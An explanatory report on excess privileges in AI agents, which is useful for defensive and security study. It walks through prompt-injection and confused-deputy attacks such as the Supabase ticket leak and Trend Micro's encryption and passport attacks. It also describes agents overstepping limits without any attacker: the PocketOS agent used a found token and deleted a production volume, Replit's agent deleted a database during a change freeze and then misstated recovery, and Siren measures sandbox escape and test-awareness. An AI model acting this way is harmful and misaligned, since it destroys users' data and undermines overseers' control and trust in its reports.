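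The security non-profit OWASP covers inherited rights in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, under item ASI03, "Identity & Privilege Abuse". When announcing the list, OWASP (2025) linked this item to incidents in which leaked credentials let agents "operate far beyond their intended scope". *OWASP ASI03*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, treats "un-scoped inheritance" as central to the item, meaning that an agent receives rights that nobody has narrowed to its task.

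According to Skverer, ASI03 defines an agent's identity to include "both the agent's defined persona and any authentication material that represents it". Under this definition, giving a sub-agent its parent's keys changes the sub-agent's identity, even if its name and instructions describe a much smaller job.

### How common excess rights are

Neither OWASP's list nor incident records can show how many agents have excess rights. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns OWASP categories to 451 records, some of them research demonstrations, and cautions that the categories index mechanisms rather than estimate real-world risk. The registry also doesn't count agents that had excess rights but never caused an incident.

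*SkillScope* (2026), by Wu, Wang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and other Chinese universities, measures the narrower problem of excess behaviour in agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a procedure. The team collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. They found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of these, just under 10%.

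One skill was supposed to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. It also instructed the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram and to collect network settings and command history from the user's machine, none of which was needed to produce the chart.

To find such cases, the researchers' software mapped the actions in each skill's instructions and code and compared them with the skill's stated purpose. This left 8,328 skills with at least one suspicious action. The software then generated requests a user might make, checked whether each request authorised the suspicious action, and reran the skill without that action to see whether the task still succeeded. An action counted as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the task did not need it.

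The researchers tested the software on 200 skills they had labelled by hand. It achieved an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that combines how many of its findings were correct with how many real cases it found. Half of the test skills were over-privileged, compared with about a tenth in the marketplaces, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the findings there. For example, if the software wrongly flagged 3% of the clean skills in the marketplaces, about 1,900 of the 6,590 skills it flagged would be false alarms.

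The 10% figure also can't be read as a share of agents, because a skill that nobody installed counts as much as a popular one. Wu and colleagues looked at what skills do, so their figure leaves out rights that an agent's account holds but no skill uses. The default account on Vertex AI would not have appeared in it.

### Why broad rights usually win

People soon complain when an agent lacks a right it needs, but an excess right can go unnoticed for years. Developers therefore regularly hear that they should add rights and hardly ever that they should remove them.

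The cost of an incident may also fall largely on other people. Suppose a team at the retailer is deciding whether to give its agent a right that the agent has a 10% chance of needing this year. Lacking it when needed would cost the team $500 in working time, so withholding the right costs the team $50 on average. Granting it creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident that costs the company $5 million, which is $500 on average. If the team's budget bears only 5% of that, granting the right costs the team $25 on average, less than the $50 cost of withholding it.

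The team saves money by granting the right, and the company loses. In general, the team will grant a right when

$$p f > s q L$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent needs the right, $f$ is the cost of the failure, $q$ is the chance of an incident, $L$ is the loss and $s$ is the team's share of that loss. The company as a whole should leave out $s$. The numbers here are invented, and in practice nobody knows $q$, which makes it even easier for the team to ignore.

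Rights also tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* describes servers that request more permissions as developers add features but keep them all after those features are removed. Removing an old permission might break something, and people rarely get credit for preventing an incident. Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto* argues that everyone agrees they need permissions software but does little about it. Oso has an interest in changing this, but its explanation is plausible: excess rights mattered less when they belonged to employees, who seldom used them.

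Agents could ask the user to approve each action instead of receiving broad rights in advance, but these prompts interrupt the user and seem to remove few rights in practice. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not show that 93% of approvals were careless.

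Platforms have a reasonable case for broad defaults because they don't know what a customer's agent will do, and a new customer may not know which permissions it will need. If the first agent fails with a series of access errors, the customer may give up, or grant it an administrator role to make the errors stop. A default that works immediately could then be safer than that role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also links broad access to agents' usefulness. People want agents to handle tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to provide many tools and credentials from the start.

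This argument justifies giving an agent enough access to start and do something useful, but it is a weaker reason to let a first agent read every bucket in a project. Google's advice to use a dedicated service account implies that agents on Vertex AI can run with less access. A platform could start by giving the agent access to one bucket that the customer picks, and ask again when the agent needs another. That would add a step to the set-up, and some customers would probably still select every bucket.

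Companies have long given employees broad rights for a similar practical reason. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that they settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software could in principle set permissions for each task. But the software would have to judge correctly what the task requires, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites evidence that even leading models both grant access a task does not require and withhold access that it does.

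## How can a person without access make an agent use its rights for them?

Someone who wants data they aren't allowed to see can try to make an agent that already has access fetch it for them, instead of stealing a password. An agent that does this is called a confused deputy, a term that comes from an accident on a shared computer in the 1970s.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy changed inessential details and called the story "nearly true". Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used, in a statistics file in its own directory, so Tymshare's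 staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who could not change the billing file directly learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Restricting where the compiler can write doesn't work well. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory would still be exposed. If it refused to write anywhere in the directory, it would turn away users with legitimate access to a file there. Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became unsafe later, when someone gave the compiler the licence.

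Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. When it opened a file, it could not specify which of the two to use. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a solution based on capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to change the billing file could not provide a capability for it.

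### From the compiler to an agent

The assistant at Dana's company, which queries the database as reports_app, is in much the same position as the compiler.

| | Hardy's compiler | The retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Its own authority | A licence to write to any file in its directory | The rights of reports_app |
| The person without access | A user who may not change the billing file | A colleague who may not see orders |
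| What that person supplies | A file name | A question |
| What the system checks | The compiler's licence | The rights of reports_app |

An agent gives a person without access more control than the compiler did. The compiler did one fixed thing with the file name it received, but someone who writes to an agent can choose the action as well as its target. An agent may also follow instructions in a document that somebody else wrote, whereas the compiler took its file name only from the person who ran it.

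People can misuse an agent's rights either by having few rights themselves and making a direct request to an agent with many, or by planting text that the agent reads while it works for a user with many rights.

A database could block a colleague's direct request for orders if it knew which colleague was asking. That check would not stop planted text when the agent is working for a manager who is allowed to see all the orders.

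### A user who simply asks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example. An organisation lets an agent write to files across its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to delete them.

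An agent can also reveal restricted information to someone who has no malicious intent. The same guidance mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the user's. An employee who asks it why a manager is busy on Thursday might learn about a disciplinary hearing.

Instructions in the agent's prompt offer little protection against a persistent user. Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, tested an agent restricted by such instructions. A signed-in user's direct request for employee records failed, but the agent retrieved them after the user supplied invented examples suggesting that the records were the user's own.

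### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated the planted-text version on a database from Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers and publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with them. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the finding that July in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025).

In the scenario, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database through service_role, a role exempt from row-level security. Customers write the tickets, and an attacker has put instructions for the agent in one of them. The agent follows the instructions, reads private data from the database and writes it into a text field the attacker can see.

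The attacker only needs to be able to submit a ticket. The database receives valid queries from a role that has permission to run them, and the developer who started the task has made an ordinary request.

Willison calls the underlying conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An agent often gets these from several tools, but General Analysis found all three in Supabase's server alone.

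The demonstration showed that the attack was possible on a database set up for the purpose. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) that it knew of no reported case of a customer losing data this way. It accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards could expose private data, and said this was true of any company's database.

Supabase disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It said the database still enforced its rules, although an MCP server might operate with higher privileges, as this one did. This is technically correct, since PostgreSQL was following its own rules when it exempted the role. But row-level security could not protect customers while the agent used that role, so their data could still appear in a stranger's ticket.

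### What Supabase changed

Supabase had already tried to make agents less likely to follow planted instructions. Its server wrapped query results in a warning not to obey any commands they contained, and Supabase tested this on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It also experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

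The company also let customers limit what an agent could do by making its connection read-only, confining it to one project or switching off groups of tools. Read-only access would have blocked the last step of the demonstration, in which the agent had to write the stolen data into the database. But the agent could still have read the data, and if it could also send email, it could have passed the data on that way.

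Supabase's main advice to developers was never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real customers), but to use a test database or anonymised records instead. It also recommended approving each tool call by hand, but warned that people tire of doing so.

This advice is sound, but the people who most need it may have no test database to connect an agent to. Supabase itself observed that many people who build apps with AI work alone, have no security team and develop directly on their production database.

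Supabase also said that it was working on access tokens with narrower permissions, a production mode that would restrict riskier behaviour, and an MCP server that would use a customer's existing permissions and row-level rules. Unlike the warnings, these changes would limit what a misled agent could do. Supabase now begins the set-up instructions for its MCP server by asking developers to read its security advice.

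### Trend Micro's database agents

*Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (Park, Trend Micro, 2026) describes attacks on three kinds of agent: one that queries a PostgreSQL database through a supposedly read-only MCP server, one that sorts support tickets, and one that reads passports to check customers' identities. In each attack, text from an outsider leads the agent to use its approved tools against the organisation it works for, a technique Park calls "return-to-tool".

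The read-only server had a flaw that let certain queries get around the restriction. Researchers had publicly disclosed the flaw more than a year earlier, but a packaged copy of the server on Docker Hub, a public software library, still contained it. People and automated systems had downloaded that copy more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro reported the copy to Docker in January 2026, and it disappeared from the library shortly afterwards.

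The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many companies were exposed, since one company can download the same package many times and some users only try it out. Agents can make an old flaw like this one more serious. An employee is unlikely to type the necessary sequence of queries by accident, but an agent might run it by following instructions in a support ticket.

In the ticket-sorting attack, planted text led the agent to encrypt every email address in the customer table with a key that only the attacker had. The agent used encryption functions already available in the database, so the attacker didn't need to install malicious software, and a tool that looks for unfamiliar programs would have found none.

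In the passport attack, hidden text in the image of one customer's passport led the agent to disclose other customers' records. Park tested 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and reported full or partial success against nearly every vendor, so the weakness was not limited to one company's models. The results don't measure how often attacks succeed in general, because Park counted partial successes and was looking for text that worked.

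The examples don't fully support Park's claim that these attacks defeat an organisation that "did everything right", including giving the agent's role only the permissions it needed. In one, an agent handling support tickets posts the company's authentication tokens in a public comment thread, but sorting tickets doesn't require access to those tokens or the right to rewrite every customer's email address. With narrower rights, the agent couldn't have carried out either attack, even after reading the same planted text.

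Park's argument is stronger for the passport agent. Permissions on whole tables don't help much if an agent needs the customer table, because the record it needs is in the same table as the ones it should leave alone. Protecting those records requires limiting which rows the agent's role can access.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used a company's own AI tool while stealing about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance published an incident report on 3 November, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report's findings.

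The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) adds that the attackers drained the funds through a third engineer's computer and were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer.

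Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". Segal also calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI tools.

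These accounts do not specify what the tool was allowed to do or whose rights it used, so three explanations fit the published sequence of events. If the tool could reach the developers' systems and the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy, and the attackers misused it by asking it directly. If it had only the engineer's rights, the attackers had already gained those rights with the computer, and the tool may simply have saved them time. They might also have used it to plant text for the two developers' agents.

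Whichever it was, the AI tool was one step in a longer attack. The attackers still needed stolen credentials and access to the signing service to move the money. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company also dealt with ordinary access in its response, rebuilding systems and retiring credentials connected with the affected engineers.

### Instruction rank and access rights

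In research on agents, "privilege" can also mean how much weight a model gives to an instruction, which is separate from what a database or file system lets the agent do.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ranks of text. System instructions, which usually come from the developer, rank highest. User messages come next, followed by whatever the agent's tools return, such as files, web pages and database rows. AI companies train their models to give priority to the higher ranks, so a model should treat an order in a support ticket as part of the ticket's contents.

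The database checks the rights of the agent's role, not these ranks. If a developer puts "you may read the payroll table" in the system instructions, which have the highest rank, the database will still reject the query if the role lacks that right. It will also run any query the role permits, even when the model is following instructions in a customer's ticket, which has the lowest rank.

The database also applies the same rule to every query, whereas a model learned its ranking in training and may apply it correctly to one wording of an attack and wrongly to another. The model also depends on labels that the surrounding software attaches to each piece of text. He et al. found that when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, untrusted text can arrive looking like an order from the user.

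### Is prompt injection the real fault?

One could argue that the fault lies in the model's willingness to follow planted instructions rather than in the agent's rights. The Supabase demonstration supports this view. The developer had good reason to be able to read the whole database, and nothing would have leaked if the model had only listed the tickets. Taking rights away from the agent also makes it less useful to the developer when nobody is attacking it.

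But this can't explain misuse by direct request. The employee who asks for the firewall logs to be cleaned up is a real user giving a real instruction, so a model that perfectly ignored orders in documents could still obey it. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records although it had no language model to mislead.

Even for planted text, resistance has to hold up against repeated attempts. If a model follows a planted instruction with probability $p$, and an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

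$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose someone sends the retailer 50 tickets with planted instructions, and the model follows such instructions one time in 100. The chance that at least one ticket works is about 39%. If a better model follows them one time in 1,000, the chance falls to about 5%.

Narrower rights reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Suppose the agent can read the records of all 200,000 customers but needs only those of the 2,000 with open tickets, and one successful attack exposes every record it can read. The table shows the average number of records exposed.

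| | Access to 200,000 records | Access to 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows 1 attempt in 100 | 79,000 | 790 |
| Model follows 1 attempt in 1,000 | 9,800 | 98 |

These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from failures, and a company may notice the first few strange tickets and block the sender. The table still shows why the two measures work well together, since each reduces the risk the other leaves.

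A company can rely more on the limit of 2,000 records than on the figure of 1 in 1,000. The limit holds whatever the ticket contains, as long as the agent can't find another credential that gives it more access. The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from attacks that people have already tried, and a new wording could quickly make it much worse.

Narrow rights can't remove the risk from every task. An agent that answers one customer's ticket could have access to that customer's record alone, so text planted in the ticket would mostly expose that customer's own data. An agent that summarises the week's complaints has to read tickets from many customers, any of which could contain planted text. The retailer could still prevent that agent from writing anywhere customers can read, and send its summary only to the support manager.

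## Do agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them?

An agent can misuse its rights without a malicious user or a planted instruction. The best-documented case is the PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent on a routine task used a token that nobody had meant it to use. Anthropic, which made the model behind that agent, has since tested how often its models do similar things.

### The PocketOS deletion

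PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

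PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent sent a single deletion request, which Railway's interface carried out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

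The volume held the production database. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Railway later recovered the data.

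The agent went beyond its task by using a token meant for another purpose and by deleting a volume. Both actions would still have gone beyond its task if the volume had held only test data, but Crane would probably have had no reason to write about them. People mostly report the cases that end badly, so public cases are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authority.

### Where Crane's and Railway's accounts differ

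Crane and Abdelwahab disagree partly because Crane wrote before the data was recovered and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, wrote afterward. Early press reports also predate the recovery. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* follows Crane and describes PocketOS running on the old backup "with significant data gaps", so a reader who saw no later coverage would think the data was permanently lost.

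They also disagree about the token. Crane says that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", with full administrative power. Narrower tokens were available, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

Crane seems to be wrong about environments and projects but largely right about operations. Abdelwahab's list of token types contains no ordinary token that can only manage web addresses. Abdelwahab describes only the permissions that users approve for outside applications as "granular". If the web addresses belonged to PocketOS's live service, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have done the job PocketOS needed.

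Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy which disappears with the original is not a real backup. Abdelwahab says that those backups only looked unavailable, but doesn't specify whether the recovered data came from them or from Railway's off-site copies. The source matters to other customers because they can't restore an off-site copy that only Railway's staff can reach. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible.

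Crane ended with five demands for companies that connect agents to live systems. Railway met some of them, at least in part.

| What Crane asked for | What Railway changed or already had |
|---|---|
| A confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself | A 48-hour period for undoing the deletion |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Existing tokens for one workspace, project or environment, and a promise to make the choice clearer |
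| Backups stored apart from the data | Existing off-site copies, and a delay before a customer's own backups disappear |
| Published recovery times | No commitment in Abdelwahab's account |
| Limits that don't depend on the agent's instructions | The 48-hour period, which applies whatever the agent's instructions are |

Railway's *Changelog #0288* gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason for the 48-hour undo period. The confirmation step Crane wanted would have kept the database up. With an undo period, the rental companies still lose service until somebody notices the deletion and reverses it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so for PocketOS the interruption might have been short. Many customers also run automated programs that routinely delete volumes, and an undo period lets these keep working, whereas manual confirmation would break them.

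Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user pick the projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools, but this claim is too strong. The PocketOS agent called Railway's interface directly with a token from a file, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if such a token were still in a file it could read.

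### The agent's written explanation

Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession and relies on it heavily.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. The model wrote it afterwards, for a user who had just lost a database and wanted to know what went wrong. The model could accurately report what it had done from its conversation history, but that history probably did not fully record what had caused its actions. A language model can write a convincing account of a careless guess even if nothing like a guess took place. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*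 similarly advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot.

Some of the agent's explanation can be checked. A log of the session would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environments used the volume. The agent's claim to have violated everything can be compared with the rule it quoted, which forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's purpose but not its wording, and the quoted rule does not fully support the claim.

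The confession also leaves out the agent's use of a token that PocketOS had created for something else, which gave the agent the power to delete anything. The faults it lists are guessing, acting without being asked, not understanding the action and not reading the documentation. Someone who relied on the confession to decide what to fix might write a better rule about destructive commands and leave the token where it was.

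### Replit and Kiro

In two other well-known cases, the agent didn't need to find a stray credential because it already had access to a live system.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction several times, but the agent deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but he got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating its customers' development and production databases automatically. The agent's mistake about recovery is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own accident.

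The other case involved AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been disrupted for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said the agent had chosen to delete an environment and rebuild it. Amazon replied that the disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region in mainland China, and that the cause was user error. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected because somebody had misconfigured the access controls. The company argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon has since added safeguards, including requiring a second person to review access to production.

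### What Anthropic's system cards report

Before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic had already seen its models use other people's credentials. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety test results published in February 2026, describes several cases from internal use. In one, the model had a task on GitHub but was not signed in. Instead of asking the user to sign in, it searched for an access token, found one it recognised as somebody else's, and used it. In another, it used a token for the messaging service Slack it had come across on the machine.

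The same model ran the PocketOS agent two months later, and that agent followed a similar pattern. It lacked access for its next step, looked for a credential, found one and used it. The card makes it hard to dismiss the PocketOS deletion as unforeseeable, though it doesn't prove that the same tendency caused it.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reports that earlier versions of the model had searched the machines they ran on for credentials and tried to get around restrictions. In some cases they obtained credentials that the developers had not meant to make available, for messaging, code storage and Anthropic's own services. The card also describes a case that involved no such credentials. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation on a shared server, and it stopped every similar evaluation, including those of other users, despite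 specific warnings to be careful.

These cards contain examples of bad behaviour partly because Anthropic looked for them, and the models were improving in other respects. *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations.

Later cards report how often such behavior occurs during real work inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that monitoring caught the model occasionally trying to get around network restrictions or the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). The card for Mythos 5.1 also reports a rate below 0.01%, and adds that an outside partner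 saw that model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its test environment.

Anthropic's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 is per completion, and an agent produces many completions in a single task. If a task takes 200 completions and the problems are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of tasks. The true share of tasks could be far lower, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit and problems may cluster in a few difficult tasks. It could also be higher if the monitoring missed cases.

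According to both cards, the agents made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of their own. That fits the PocketOS case, where the agent was trying to fix a mismatch. A company therefore can't expect to spot this behaviour by looking for agents with strange aims.

### How often models use what they find

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test Anthropic built to measure the behaviour directly. The test gives a model a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something outside it that would help with the task.

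Anthropic's Siren test uses 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may mention urgency or ask the model to search for something, but it never asks the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what lies outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds each one, so the model can't affect real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

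Siren distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Suppose the retailer's agent lacks a password it needs to repair a sales report. If it tries to open a folder outside its sandbox, it has reached outside. If it takes a password from that folder and logs in, it has used an outside resource. Whether that use was misaligned, in Anthropic's terms, depends on whether the agent could reasonably have thought it was allowed.

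Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives rates for using credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. 杨 reports rates from Siren for use without reasonable authorisation.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Used them without reasonable authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
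| Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The two columns probably differ because the first counts every use and the second only the unauthorised ones, though the tests may also have differed in other ways. Either way, the newest models do far better than Mythos 5. With 1,700 scenarios per model, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% would come to about three cases, which could easily be chance.

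Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, likewise puts the lowest rates of unauthorised use at 0.6% to 1.6%, but these figures leave out most of the boundary-crossing. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Based on these ranges, about 2% to 8% of those cases ended in unauthorised use. An agent that only looks around outside the sandbox may do no damage, but a company would still want to know if its agent was reading confidential files in a fifth of its tasks.

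Mythos 5's rate of problems in Anthropic's internal use was comparable to Opus 5's, below 0.01% of completions, but it misused outside resources in about a quarter of Siren's scenarios. The rates differ because Siren counts whole scenarios rather than completions, and because every scenario contains a weak sandbox and something tempting outside it. Most ordinary tasks have neither. 杨 reports that Anthropic warns against treating Siren's rates as probabilities for real use.

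Siren's figures are better read as estimates of what happens when an agent has both a reason to cross a boundary and a way to do it. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on the test, points out that deployed agents also encounter missing credentials and useful objects they aren't authorized to use. A company could combine Siren's figures with an estimate of how often such opportunities arise on its own systems. If 1 task in 500 presented one and the agent misused 1.6% of them, about 1 task in 31,000 would end in misuse.

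### A model that suspects it is being tested

The newest models may be better at staying within their limits, or they may be more cautious because they suspect a test. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 96% of the time a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

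Suspicion could hide a great deal. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of the scenarios. It misuses outside resources at a rate $r_s$ when it suspects a test and $r_u$ when it does not. The rate that the researchers observe is then

$$r = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u$$

and since $r_s$ cannot be below zero,

$$r_u \le \frac{r}{1-a}$$

If a model nearly always suspects a test, a low score puts very little limit on what it does when it has no suspicion. With an observed rate of 3.1%, a model that suspected a test half the time could have an unsuspecting rate of at most 6.2%, which would still be reassuring. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, the ceiling would be about 78%. This ceiling is not an estimate, since reaching it would require the model never to misuse anything when suspicious, and the 96% comes from a different test.

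A model that believes it is in a simulation might instead use a stray password more freely, since no real person would be harmed. Anthropic tested this explanation when it assessed several cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models had taken harmful actions during exercises. The researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. At least in that transcript, belief in a simulation did not fully explain the model's actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

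Comparing two versions of a test on the same model avoids some of the difficulty. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the researchers added a description of the sandbox and its limits to the system prompt, with an instruction to stop and report missing permissions. The added text might itself make a model suspect a test, but the size of the drop suggests that many of the attempts happened because the limits were unclear rather than because of a settled tendency to ignore them.

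Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Its researchers think training on examples of staying within limits may have helped. Measuring how often agents exceed their authority in real work would avoid most of the problem of models suspecting a test, but it would count only behaviour that monitoring can detect.

### The assumption that only attackers cause escalation

Agents can exceed their authority without hostile input, although some formal models of privilege escalation, including that of Ji and colleagues, assume that only hostile input causes this. By Crane's account, the agent at PocketOS deleted the volume after it met an ordinary error in a routine task, and nobody had planted the token or written an instruction to delete the volume.

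The Siren results alone would leave more room for doubt, because the researchers chose the bait, weakened the sandbox and sometimes made the task sound urgent. Arguably, that made them mild adversaries. This objection doesn't apply to the cases in Anthropic's system cards or to the PocketOS deletion, where people had left the credentials accessible for other reasons.

It can still be reasonable to narrow a study by assuming an adversary. A researcher testing whether a defence stops planted instructions doesn't have to model every accident as well. But if a company relies on that defence to prevent accidents too, its protection depends on what triggers the defence. A fixed rule that forbids agents to delete production volumes works the same way whatever led to the attempt. A defence that restricts the agent only after it has read text from an outsider might not have been triggered at PocketOS,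 because the agent could have gone from the error message to the token to the deletion without reading anything an outsider wrote.

The assumption that only attackers cause escalation also affects how companies estimate risk. It implies that an agent that never reads outside text is safe, so a company can give it broad rights. If agents can also escalate without an attacker, the risk depends on how many tasks they carry out as well. Suppose the retailer's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends with the agent misusing a credential it has found. That would be about 37 cases a year with no attacker involved. Most would probably be harmless, but any of them could involve the production database.

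Attackers remain more dangerous in one respect, because they can target the most valuable data and keep trying. An agent that lacks a password it needs may just use the first credential that works, which could give it access to only a test server or to the whole hosting account.

### Is the model or the access control to blame?

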